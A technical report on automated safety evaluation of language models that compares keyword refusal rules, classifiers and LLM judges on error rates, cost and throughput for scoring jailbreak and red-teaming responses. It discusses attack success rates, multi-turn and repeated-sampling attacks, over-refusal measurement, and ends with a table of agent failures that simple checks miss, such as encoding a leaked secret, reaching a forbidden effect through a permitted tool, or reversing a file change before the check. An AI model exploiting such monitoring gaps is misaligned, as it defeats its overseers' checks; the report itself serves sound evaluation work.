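# Keyword rules, classifiers and LLM judges: cost, throughput and accuracy in large-scale safety evaluation

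## What a safety evaluator decides, and how its errors are measured

Developers and outside testers check the safety of a large language model by sending it prompts, collecting the responses and counting how many are harmful. Some tests replay ordinary conversations, and others use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's training to refuse. Testers call this kind of attack red teaming. People can read a few hundred responses carefully, but a large test produces far more, so testers use an evaluator, which is any automatic procedure that takes a model's response and returns a verdict or a score on its safety.

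Consider one test case. A tester wants to know whether a model will help with fraud, so the test set includes a request for a phishing email. The model writes a response. The evaluator reads that response, usually together with the request, and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The tester does the same for every prompt and averages the ones and zeros. The average is the reported rate, and when the prompts are adversarial it goes by the name of attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out these steps as a standard pipeline for comparing attacks. For N prompts, with x as a prompt, M(x) as the model's response and E as the evaluator, the arithmetic is short:

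reported rate = (1/N) × the sum of E(x, M(x)) over all N prompts

The model's behaviour enters this formula only through E. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) showed how much that matters by changing only the evaluator. The study ran Garak, an open-source tool that attacks models automatically, and scored the same responses twice, once with Garak's own evaluators (mostly keyword rules) and once with a language model. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on 97% in one of them.

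Part of such a gap is error, and part comes from different definitions of harm. Mazeika and colleagues count a request for a keylogger as a successful attack even if the code the model writes would not run, because they want to separate a model's willingness from its skill. StrongREJECT, another common evaluator, scores a response on how convincing and specific it is, so broken code could score poorly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the criterion a tester cares about from the evaluator that stands in for it. Nobody can observe the criterion directly, so testers use reference labels, which are verdicts they treat as correct, usually from trained human raters. In practice, an evaluator's "error" means a disagreement with those labels.

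### Three kinds of evaluator and one awkward response

A keyword rule decides the verdict by checking whether a response contains a fixed text pattern. The usual version looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and marks a response as harmful if it contains none of them. It costs almost nothing to run. In *JailbreakEval*, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers and found that this method was still the second most popular, with 23.1% of usage.

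A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to output a safety label or score. The smaller ones are encoder classifiers, usually under one billion parameters, which read the whole text in one pass and don't generate any. The larger ones are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written list of harms. A classifier's training labels limit what it can recognise. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a classifier trained to spot toxic language can miss a harmful answer written in neutral words.

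An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives instructions and a response and returns a verdict. Large developers rely heavily on judges, though judges and classifiers are not always distinct. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for example, describes the judges in its automated red teaming as a mixture of prompted and fine-tuned Gemini models.

The model might answer the phishing request with an apology and a warning that phishing is illegal, then write a complete, usable email. The keyword rule would find the apology and return "harmless". A toxicity classifier may do the same, since a good phishing email is polite. A classifier trained to detect compliance is more likely to get it right, but Mazeika and colleagues found that many classifiers in earlier use were not robust to three kinds of unusual response, including those that first refuse and then comply. An LLM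 judge can get it right if its instructions cover the case. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) explicitly instructs its judge to count such "safety-washed compliance" as compliance, and *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of refusals in English and Somali, applies the same rule.

Responses that contain a refusal phrase but still answer the question may be rarer than the attention they get suggests, at least outside jailbreak tests. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 responses that a refusal filter had flagged in a bias test. Sixty-three were real refusals, including all 54 that opened with a refusal phrase. The other four were substantive answers with a refusal phrase in the middle.

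The opposite mistake, which does more damage in the evidence below, occurs when a model refuses in words that aren't on the list and the rule counts the refusal as a successful attack.

### Counting the errors

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword rule and a GPT-4 judge on the same 100 prompt–response pairs, with the majority vote of three expert annotators as the reference label. The published percentages imply these counts:

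| Evaluator | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 33 | 5 | 33 | 29 |
| GPT-4 judge | 33 | 5 | 3 | 59 |

The harmful rate is the true share of responses that are harmful, here 38 of 100. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the evaluator catches. The keyword rule and the judge each catch 33 of 38 (87%). The false negative rate is one minus recall, or 13% for both. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the evaluator flags as harmful, which is 33 of 62 (53%) for the keyword rule and 3 of 62 (5%) for the judge. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, which is 33 of 66 (50%) for the keyword rule and 33 of 36 (92%) for the judge.

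So the keyword rule would report an attack success rate of 66% and the judge 36%, against a true 38%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation, which holds on average:

reported rate = recall × harmful rate + false positive rate × (1 − harmful rate)

The keyword rule matched the reference labels 62% of the time, and the judge matched them 92% of the time. Some of these matches would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned its verdicts at random but kept its overall share of "harmful" verdicts. For the keyword rule, this is 0.38 × 0.66 for both verdicts being harmful plus 0.62 × 0.34 for both being harmless, or 0.46 in total. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so a perfect evaluator scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The keyword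 rule's kappa is (0.62 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.29, and the judge's is 0.83.

Agreement alone, which most papers call accuracy, makes an evaluator look better than it is when harm is rare. One of the datasets in Mu's comparison has 73 successful jailbreaks among 330 responses, so calling every response harmless would be 78% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, reached 85.5% accuracy on this dataset, with a precision of 64.7%.

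Kappa is better, but it also depends on the proportion of harmful responses in the sample. Erez and colleagues checked a GPT-5.2 judge against 200 human labels and found 10 false positives and 4 false negatives, for 93% accuracy and a kappa of 0.85. If only ten of the 200 responses had been harmful, the same fourteen errors would give a kappa of about 0.43. Precision also depends on that proportion. Recall and the false positive rate by definition do not, so they are easier to compare across samples, although they can still change with the kind of response.

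### Speed and coverage

Latency is the time it takes to get one verdict. Throughput is the number of responses scored per second, and a tester can raise it without changing latency by running many calls at once. If a judge takes two seconds per verdict, a million verdicts take 23 days when run one at a time. With 200 calls in parallel, throughput is 100 per second and the job finishes in under three hours. Latency matters a great deal for a filter that must act before a user sees the reply, but it mostly doesn't matter for an offline test.

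Scoring coverage, one of two senses of coverage, is the share of responses that an evaluator scores. It drops when a tester scores only a sample to save money, and it can also drop by accident. Ran and colleagues built a coverage figure into their evaluation toolkit because some judges return malformed answers. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge, a Claude model, declined to score 34 of 800 items because its own safety layer was triggered, and a human labelled them instead. At that rate, 4.25%, 42,500 of a million responses would have no verdict. These gaps are unlikely to be random, since a judge's safety layer presumably reacts most to the worst content, so a tester who dropped the unscored items would probably report too low a rate of harmful responses.

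Harm coverage is the range of harms an evaluator can recognise. An evaluator can have full scoring coverage but very little harm coverage. Ran and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier for content such as hate and violence, on two human-labelled sets of responses to harmful requests. Its recall was 0.09 on one set and 0.03 on the other.

### Estimating a rate and finding failures

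The requirements for an evaluator depend on whether a tester wants to know how often a model misbehaves or to see examples of the misbehaviour. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI does both with one set of data. Before a release, it takes past conversations and regenerates the final reply with the new model. It uses the results first to identify new kinds of misalignment and then to estimate how common known kinds will be.

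Individual mistakes affect an estimated rate only through their net effect on the count. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with 1,500 items, of which 1,000 are positive. The classifier misses 170 positives and wrongly flags 170 negatives, so it misjudges 23% of the items but still reports exactly 1,000 positives. The errors cancel only at that mix of positives and negatives. If the true share changes, the estimate becomes wrong, which is why *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), a competition on estimating such shares, treats classifying and counting as a weak method.

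To estimate a rate, a tester most needs error rates that are known and that stay the same across whatever is being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems that are equally unsafe, with a true rate of 50%, and an evaluator that is 80% accurate on both. The evaluator reports a rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other. These figures are consistent with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system's responses, and 76% and 16% on the second's, a difference that the accuracy figure does not reveal.

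When the goal is to find failures, a false alarm on one response does not make up for missing a dangerous one. Recall therefore matters most, while precision affects how many flagged responses someone must then read. A single confirmed failure can be enough, because this kind of red teaming works as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". The choice of prompts also depends on the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a set of deliberately difficult conversations and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. To estimate violation rates, it uses simulated deployment, and forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would be graded as violating the harassment policy.

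When violations are that rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. An evaluator that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in a thousand would add 100 false alarms per 100,000 turns, more than ten for every real violation. OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may have limited precision for rare behaviours.

Many attacks also keep generating responses until the evaluator labels one a success, which gives false positives more chances to occur. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false success in K independent tries as 1 − (1 − f)^K, where f is the false positive rate. At the GPT-4 judge's rate of 4.8%, the probability over twenty tries is 63%. This seems to have decided a ranking described in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), where the attack with the best reported success rate, which relies on repeated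 sampling, came out worst after a correction for the judge's precision.

### A common workload

The rest of this report uses one test as a running example. It has one million responses, about 5% of them harmful. Each prompt–response pair is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word), and an LLM judge also needs 500 tokens of instructions with every pair.

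The 5% is an assumption that falls between the rates in two kinds of real test. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that 21% of the human-labelled jailbreak responses in StrongREJECT and 45% of those in HarmBench are successful jailbreaks. OpenAI's forecasts for ordinary traffic are in the hundredths of a percent.

There are then 50,000 harmful responses and 950,000 harmless ones. Each percentage point of recall adds 500 harmful responses caught, and each point of false positive rate adds 9,500 false alarms. If the GPT-4 judge from the table kept its error rates here, it would catch about 43,400 harmful responses and wrongly flag about 46,000 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 92% to 49%, and its estimate of the share of harmful responses would be 8.9%, compared with a true share of 5%. The keyword rule's estimate would be 55%. The judge's estimate is uncertain because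 its false positive rate is based on three errors among 62 harmless responses, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

A classifier has to process one billion tokens. The LLM judge has to process 1.5 billion, a third of which are the same instructions repeated a million times.

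## Pricing an evaluation run

Most LLM judges run on a provider's computers. The tester's program sends each response to the judge through an API, an interface between programs, and the provider charges by the token. It sets one price for the text the judge reads and a higher one for the text it writes:

judge cost per response = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Encoder classifiers and guard models more often run on a machine that the tester rents by the hour. Their cost depends on how many responses the machine can get through:

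self-hosted cost per response = hourly machine price / responses scored per hour

Neither formula includes labels, training or upkeep, which cost roughly the same whether the test has a thousand responses or a million.

### Hosted judges

Providers quote prices per million tokens. The common workload has 1,500 million input tokens. Its million verdicts add 50 million output tokens if each takes 50 tokens, enough for a label and a short reason. On 27 September 2026 OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-6 family, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those rates the workload would cost 1,500 × $0.10 + 50 × $0.50, or $175. OpenAI still quoted the same rates to enterprise customers at the end of October.

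Anthropic charges the same for its small model. As of 23 November 2026, its *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices of $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Its *Claude Fable 5.2*, from the same week, lists $8 and $40 for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work. The same million verdicts would cost $14,000 with Fable 5.2, eighty times as much as with Luna. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists its newest flagship at the same two prices as Fable 5.2.

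The $14,000 may not buy a Fable verdict on every response, because Anthropic routes many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable Opus models when its safeguards flag them. Safety tests contain many such queries, and testers probably want a strong judge most for these.

| Judge | Price per million tokens, in / out | Standard | Batch | Standard, with 1,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
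| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $175 | $87.50 | $675 |
| GPT-6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $3,500 | $1,750 | $13,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $7,000 | $3,500 | $27,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $14,000 | $7,000 | $54,000 |

The batch column applies the 50% discount that both companies offer to customers who can wait for results. The tester uploads a file of requests and collects the verdicts later. There is little reason to pay the standard price for an offline test, and OpenAI's *Batch API* lists running evaluations as a typical use.

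The last column shows the cost when the judge reasons before it answers. Providers charge for reasoning tokens as output, which costs five times as much as input for all of these models. A thousand reasoning tokens therefore cost as much as 5,000 input tokens, and the bill nearly quadruples. A mid-priced model that reasons costs about as much as Fable answering directly. The section on LLM judges discusses whether reasoning improves the verdicts. Judges that reason also vary in how much they write, so a tester should first run a few hundred responses and estimate the full cost from the token counts the API returns. This pilot also accounts for language, since the same content can take a different number of tokens in Somali than in English.

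Both providers charge 10% more for certain kinds of regional processing, which a tester may need if the responses come from real users.

### Caching the instructions

The judge's 500 tokens of instructions are the same in every call. Prompt caching lets the provider save its processed version of the start of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt starts the same way. On Fable 5.2, cached tokens cost $0.20 per million instead of $8. Customers can combine this discount with the batch discount, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* (October 2026).

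Instructions of 500 tokens are too short to cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a minimum of 512 tokens for both Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, as of 5 December 2026, and the API gives no error for shorter prompts. Adding twelve tokens to the instructions would cut the Fable bill from $14,000 to about $10,100, and the Haiku bill from $175 to $130. With the batch discount as well, the Fable bill would be about $5,050.

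For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI sets the minimum at 1,024 tokens. It can still pay to lengthen the instructions that far, and OpenAI gives a formula for deciding. If M is the minimum length, r the price of reading a cached token relative to an ordinary one, w the relative price of writing one to the cache, and N the number of calls, then lengthening saves money when the original instructions are longer than

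M × (r + (w − r) / N)

For Luna, r is 0.1 and w is 1.25, so the threshold over a million calls is about 102 tokens. The 500-token instructions are well above that, and lengthening them to 1,024 tokens would lower the bill from $175 to about $135. The added text should be useful, such as worked examples of hard cases. The tester must then recheck the evaluator, because new instructions can change its verdicts.

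These figures assume that every call after the first finds the saved text, but a careless setup can raise the bill instead. The provider saves the prompt up to a marked point, and writing to the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input. If the mark comes after the response, which is different in every call, the higher rate is charged each time for saving text that no later call will use. Anthropic warns that its automatic setting does this to prompts that end in changing text. On Fable the common workload would then cost $17,000. OpenAI turns caching on by default and places the mark at the end of the latest user message, so an ordinary judge prompt of 1,500 tokens would apparently cost $212 per million on Luna instead of $175. Both companies' users can avoid this by putting the instructions first and manually placing the mark at the end of them. It also helps to wait for the first call's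 reply to begin before sending the rest, since parallel calls can't share a cache entry that doesn't exist yet.

### Classifiers on a rented machine

The best public side-by-side timing of safety classifiers is in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers rented a Microsoft Azure machine with eight V100 GPUs for $22.03 an hour and timed three classifiers on 100 conversations from a public set of red-team attempts. The classifiers were two Ettin encoders, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, and Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard model.

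At its fastest setting, the smaller encoder scored 244.8 responses per second, or about 881,000 an hour. At $22.03 an hour, that comes to $0.000025 per response.

| Classifier | Responses per second | Time for a million | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150M | 244.8 | 68 minutes | $25 |
| Ettin, 400M | 101.3 | 2.7 hours | $60 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 1.31 | 8.8 days | $4,670 |

The conversion assumes the 100 conversations were about as long as those in the common workload. A classifier takes longer on longer texts, so a tester should time it on a sample of the real responses.

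Llama Guard 4 is 187 times slower than the small encoder and costs 27 times as much as a Luna judge, but it was probably not running efficiently. A GPU normally processes far more text per second when it handles many texts together, because it loads the model's parameters once for the whole group. Jeon and colleagues tried groups of 1, 8, 32 and 64, and Llama Guard 4 produced 1.10, 1.31, 1.30 and 1.20 responses per second, so grouping hardly helped. The small encoder, by contrast, ran almost four times faster in groups of eight than one at a time.

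A rough calculation gives the maximum throughput. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a 12-billion-parameter model needs about 24 trillion for a 1,000-token conversation. Eight V100s can do at most about 1,000 trillion per second, enough for some 42 responses per second at about $150 per million responses. Real systems seldom get much more than half of the theoretical maximum, so a well-run Llama Guard 4 on this machine would cost perhaps $300 or more per million. This is less than a tenth of the measured cost but still more than Luna's $175, and it excludes the cost of processing the list of harms that a guard model also has to read. Newer GPUs do more work per dollar and could make Llama Guard 4 cheaper than Luna. On the published evidence, though, choosing a large guard model is unlikely to save money.

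The encoder may also have run slower than the hardware allowed. A 150-million-parameter model easily fits on a single GPU, so a tester could run at least one copy on each of the eight. If the benchmark used only one GPU at a time, using all eight would cut the cost from $25 per million responses to about $3. Jeon and colleagues also note that the encoders can run without a GPU, on an Azure machine that costs $0.25 an hour, but they don't give its speed. To match $25 per million, that machine would have to score 2.8 responses per second, and a million responses would take about four days.

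Running keyword rules on the common workload costs a few cents. At about four characters per token, the workload is four gigabytes of text, which an ordinary processor can search for a list of phrases in minutes.

### Speed limits

A tester who rents a machine can double the speed of a run by renting a second one, at the same total cost, because each machine runs for half as long. With a hosted judge, the provider limits the speed. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, as of 1 December 2026, lists limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute that vary by customer tier.

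Customers on Start, the lowest standard tier, can send Haiku 5.5 two million input tokens a minute. That allows about 22 verdicts per second, so the common workload would take 12.5 hours. The Scale tier's limit is ten million, which cuts the time to 2.5 hours. The number of parallel calls needed is the target number of verdicts per second multiplied by the seconds each verdict takes. The 200 parallel calls in the earlier example, at two seconds each, use nine million input tokens a minute, which only the Scale tier allows among the standard tiers. A Start customer who opened 200 calls would mostly get errors, since about 44 are enough to reach that tier's limit. Anthropic also restricts how quickly traffic can grow, so even a Scale customer has to build up to full speed.

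Caching also shortens the run, because cached tokens don't count towards the input limit. With the instructions cached, the customer on the Start tier would finish in a little over eight hours. If the judge uses a thousand reasoning tokens per verdict, output becomes the bottleneck and the same job on the same tier takes about 44 hours.

For an expensive judge, the monthly spending cap can matter more than any of this. The cap is $500 on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. At standard prices without caching, a Start customer would need 28 months to run the common workload through Fable 5.2. Customers can ask for a higher tier, but they should do so before the test begins.

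Batch processing replaces the per-minute token limits with a queue. OpenAI aims to finish each batch within 24 hours. It allows up to 50,000 requests and 200 megabytes per file. With 1,500-token prompts, a file reaches the size limit first, at around 33,000 requests, so the common workload would need about 30 files. OpenAI also caps the number of tokens queued for each model. If a batch runs out of time, OpenAI charges for the finished requests, cancels the others and lists them in an error file. The tester must resubmit the cancelled requests, or scoring coverage will drop. Anthropic's queue holds between 200,000 and 500,000 requests, depending on the tier, so a tester must submit a million requests in stages.

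OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, as OpenAI confirmed in November 2026, but rate limits restrict its throughput. The limits in OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, as of May 2026, range from 10,000 tokens a minute for free accounts to 500,000 for the highest tier. At the top rate, the common workload's billion tokens take 33 hours. A free account would need 200 days because it can make only 5,000 requests a day. OpenAI now also accepts moderation requests in batches, which have separate limits. Ran and colleagues measured very low recall, so the endpoint is a poor choice for jailbreak tests even though it is free.

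### Fixed costs and the break-even volume

An encoder at $25 per million looks much cheaper than any judge, but someone has to train it first. Training needs labelled examples, machine time and staff, and the classifier needs new labels and retraining when attacks or policies change. A judge has fixed costs too, mainly the human labels that a tester uses to check it. The classifier needs those as well, so they cancel out of the comparison. What counts is the extra fixed cost of the classifier:

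break-even volume = extra fixed cost / (judge cost per response − classifier cost per response)

Labels can come from people or from other models. Jeon and colleagues used a panel of seven automatic judges on 563,216 prompt–response pairs, producing nearly four million verdicts. Five of the judges were prompted language models, which would have cost about $5,700 in total at the paper's list prices and the common workload's token counts. Each human label costs far more, so testers usually buy fewer of them.

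As an illustration, a tester might buy 5,000 human labels at $1 each, train for a day on the eight-GPU machine for about $530, and spend about $4,500 of staff time on upkeep over the following year, for a total of roughly $10,000. The volume at which a $25-per-million encoder recovers this cost depends almost entirely on the price of the judge it replaces.

| Judge replaced | Judge cost per million | Break-even volume |
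|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, batch | $87.50 | 160 million responses |
| GPT-6 Luna, standard | $175 | 67 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, 1,000 reasoning tokens | $675 | 15 million |
| GPT-6 Sol, standard | $3,500 | 2.9 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard | $14,000 | 720,000 |

For a single test of a million responses, the encoder costs less than Fable but far more than Luna. The comparison is fair only if the two evaluators are about equally accurate, and in Jeon and colleagues' tests the encoders were more accurate than some judges and less accurate than others. If Llama Guard 4 really cost $4,670 per million, using it instead of Luna would never save money, because each response would cost more to evaluate.

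Judge prices can also fall while the classifier is still in training. On 4 October 2026 Anthropic still listed Haiku 4.5, at $1 and $5, as its current small model. At those prices the common workload would have cost $1,750, and the encoder in the example would have broken even at 5.8 million responses. By late November Haiku 5.5 had cut the judge's price tenfold and raised the break-even point to 67 million. OpenAI's prices also fell, though less sharply. At the rates in OpenAI's *Pricing* of 21 September 2026, the workload would have cost $360 with GPT-5.6 Luna, about twice as much as with its successor. A tester who trains a classifier is betting that the price gap will last long enough to recover the investment, which is reasonable if the alternative is a flagship model but a poor bet if it is the cheapest one.

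OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users, so a tester starting now would need to use another provider or fine-tune an open model on rented hardware.

### Judging as a share of the whole run

A model has to write a million responses before anyone can judge them. Writing them costs more than reading them because most of the tokens are output. If each 1,000-token pair in the common workload consists of a 200-token prompt and an 800-token response, generation at API prices costs $420 with GPT-6 Luna as the model under test and $33,600 with Claude Fable 5.2.

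| Model under test | Generating the responses | Share of total with a Luna judge | Share of total with a Fable judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $420 | 29% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $8,400 | 2% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $33,600 | 0.5% | 29% |

In a test of an expensive model, replacing a Luna judge with an encoder would save $150 out of nearly $34,000, so the choice between them should rest on accuracy. There is even a case for upgrading the judge from Luna to Sol, which would add about 10% to the total. But when a flagship judge grades a cheap model, judging accounts for almost the whole bill.

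Generation takes an even larger share of the cost when the model under test reasons before answering or when the attack has several steps. Jeon and colleagues ran multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful request over several messages, and needed three to six API calls to produce each final response. A single judge needs only one call to score that response, but a panel of seven, like the one that labelled their training data, would increase judging's share of the cost.

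With live traffic, the operator has already paid for the responses, so judging is the only extra cost, and it recurs every day. A service that produces ten million replies a day, at the common workload's length, would pay $1,750 a day for a Luna judge at standard prices, or about $640,000 a year. The encoder would cost $250 a day and recover its $10,000 within a week compared with Luna at standard prices, or in 16 days compared with Luna at the batch price. An operator that builds on OpenAI's models can also get moderation scores with each reply, without a separate moderation request.

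## Keyword rules: what they catch and where they fail

The usual keyword rule looks for refusals rather than harm. It assumes that every prompt in the test asks for something harmful, so any response that isn't a refusal must be a successful attack. The procedure has three steps:

1. Normalise the text by converting it to lower case and replacing typographic characters, such as curly apostrophes, with plain ones.
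2. Search it for each phrase on a list of refusals.
3. Return "harmless" if any phrase appears and "harmful" if none does.

The keyword lists vary a lot. *SLDR* (2026) uses six phrases, including "cannot", "sorry" and "it's important to". *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* uses 18, mostly apologies, statements of inability and openings such as "As an AI". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30, and also counts a response as a refusal if it begins with a provider's blocking message or has fewer than ten characters. The study applied this rule to about 215,000 responses at no API cost.

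A rule can also search only the opening of a response. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) uses the first 200 characters. This avoids mistaking a stray phrase in the middle of a full answer for a refusal, but misses refusals after a long preamble.

### Four errors

Suppose again that the request is for a phishing email.

| Model's response | Rule's verdict | Correct verdict | Effect on reported rate |
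|---|---|---|---|
| "Scams like this ruin lives. Here is how to spot one." | Harmful | Harmless | Too high |
| An apology and a legal warning, then a usable email | Harmless | Harmful | Too low |
| A paragraph about trout, or one word repeated | Harmful | Harmless | Too high |
| A refusal in Somali | Harmful | Harmless | Too high |

The unlisted refusal, the irrelevant answer and the Somali refusal all raise the reported rate because the rule labels a response harmful unless it contains a listed phrase. Any harmless response that the list's author didn't foresee therefore counts as a success for the attacker. When harm is rare, as in the common workload, more responses are harmless and could be miscounted this way.

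Keyword rules can miss most refusals if the wording is not on their list. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) checked phrase matching against 50 hand-labelled responses. The published accuracies imply 25 refusals and 25 compliant answers. The rule recognised all the compliant answers but only nine of the refusals, so it would have reported 82% compliance instead of 50%. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives the example of a model that objects that a request "perpetuates a harmful stereotype" without writing "I cannot", which such rules miss. The labelling criteria in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also count an answer as a refusal if it stays on topic but leaves out everything a user could act on. Such answers are even harder to cover with a list because they may contain no refusal phrase.

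Keyword rules can also count a harmful answer as a refusal because it contains a listed phrase, even if the model doesn't apologise. A chemistry answer that notes "it's important to wear gloves" would count as a refusal under the six-phrase list. The 18-phrase list includes "As an", which also matches "As an example".

Garbled text is common in experiments that interfere with a model's internals. *Look Before You Steer* amplifies individual features inside a model and compares its keyword rule with an independent judge at eight strengths. Agreement fell to 60% and 50% at the two highest strengths, where the model's output collapsed into repetition. Keyword rules can also misclassify coherent, harmless answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that responds to a request for fake news with a joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds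 that it is false. The rule counts this as a successful attack.

The five published lists that Ran and colleagues reproduce contain only English phrases. A rule built on any of them would miss nearly every refusal written entirely in another language. If one response in ten were such a refusal, the reported rate would rise by ten percentage points, which is twice the true rate in the common workload.

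### The rule against human labels

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested six evaluators on 300 prompt–response pairs. Two hundred came from jailbreak attacks, mostly on an open chat model called Vicuna. The other 100 were benign examples from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak pairs, and their majority vote served as the reference label.

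| Evaluator | Agreement | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 judge | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B judge | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The percentages work out to 110 harmful responses and 190 harmless ones. The rule caught 100 of the harmful responses, as many as GPT-4, but it also flagged 122 harmless ones, compared with GPT-4's 19. It would have reported a harmful rate of 74% instead of 37%. At least 32 of its false alarms must have come from the benign questions, because the jailbreak pairs included only 90 harmless responses. The rule assumes that a response without a refusal is harmful, but a model has no reason to refuse an innocent question. On ordinary traffic, a refusal list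 would therefore flag nearly every normal reply.

The models in this comparison are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current judges or guard models. The keyword rule, however, did hardly any better two years later in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, the source of the first section's worked example of error rates. That comparison used 100 pairs from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, with a similar keyword list and the same version of GPT-4 and scoring prompt. The rule's false positive rate was again above half, at 53%, compared with 5% for GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 92% of the time, nearly matching the annotators' 93% agreement with one another. In both comparisons, the rule and GPT-4 missed the same share of harmful responses, so the whole gap between them comes from false positives. The study used GPT-4 for its main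 experiments but the keyword rule for two further datasets, which makes those success rates hard to compare with the main ones.

The false positive rate can also be far lower. Wan and colleagues scored 1,040 responses from Llama-2 and Llama-3 to GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. One annotator judged 48 of the attacks successful. The rule flagged 41 of these and 27 of the other 992 responses, a false positive rate of 2.7%. The most likely explanation is that these models refused almost everything, in stock phrases that were on the list. Still, 40% of the flagged responses were false positives, and the rule gave a success rate of 6.5% instead of 4.6%.

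A false positive rate that ranges from under 3% to over 60% is a serious problem for comparing models. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, the share of refusals that the rule missed varied from 7.0% to 30.5% across model versions, and was highest for the versions that appeared to refuse least. At those extremes, two models that each refused 90% of harmful requests could show attack success rates of about 16% and 37%. The study therefore relies on the order of its results rather than the size of the gaps. Large differences are easier to trust. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, all eight evaluators, including the keyword rule, ranked an attack that disables the model's internal refusal mechanism far above GCG.

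*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma et al., 2025) reports that, on dangerous science questions, string matching was 63.8% accurate and a GPT-5 judge was 85.2% accurate. String matching was still slightly more accurate than WildGuard, a guard model (62.0%), and much more accurate than OpenAI's moderation endpoint (44.2%), so a trained model isn't automatically better than a list of phrases.

Keyword rules work best when the tester wants to measure refusal itself, such as whether a model turns down harmless questions. On responses to XSTest, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found 90.0% agreement with human labels for string matching and 96.3% for WildGuard. The rules can overcount or undercount refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a set of refusal patterns agreed with human raters on 80% of 200 responses and counted more refusals than the raters did. *Beyond Shallow Alignment*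 (2026) tested a base model, one that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, on XSTest. String matching put its refusal rate at 0.4%, while a guard model put it at 3.2%, probably because base models don't reliably refuse in standard phrases.

### Rules that test an exact fact

A rule can be much more accurate when the failure is itself an exact fact, which a program can check directly.

| Failure | What the rule checks | What it can't detect |
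|---|---|---|
| The model leaks a secret | Whether a random string that the tester planted appears in the output | A secret that the model encodes, splits up or describes |
| An agent uses a forbidden tool | The tool name and arguments in the log | The same effect through a permitted tool |
| The model reveals personal data | Formats such as card or phone numbers | Names, or numbers written as words |
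| An agent alters a protected file | Whether the file's contents differ before and after | A change that the agent reverses before the check |

An agent here is a model that can act through software tools, and a tool call is its request to use one.

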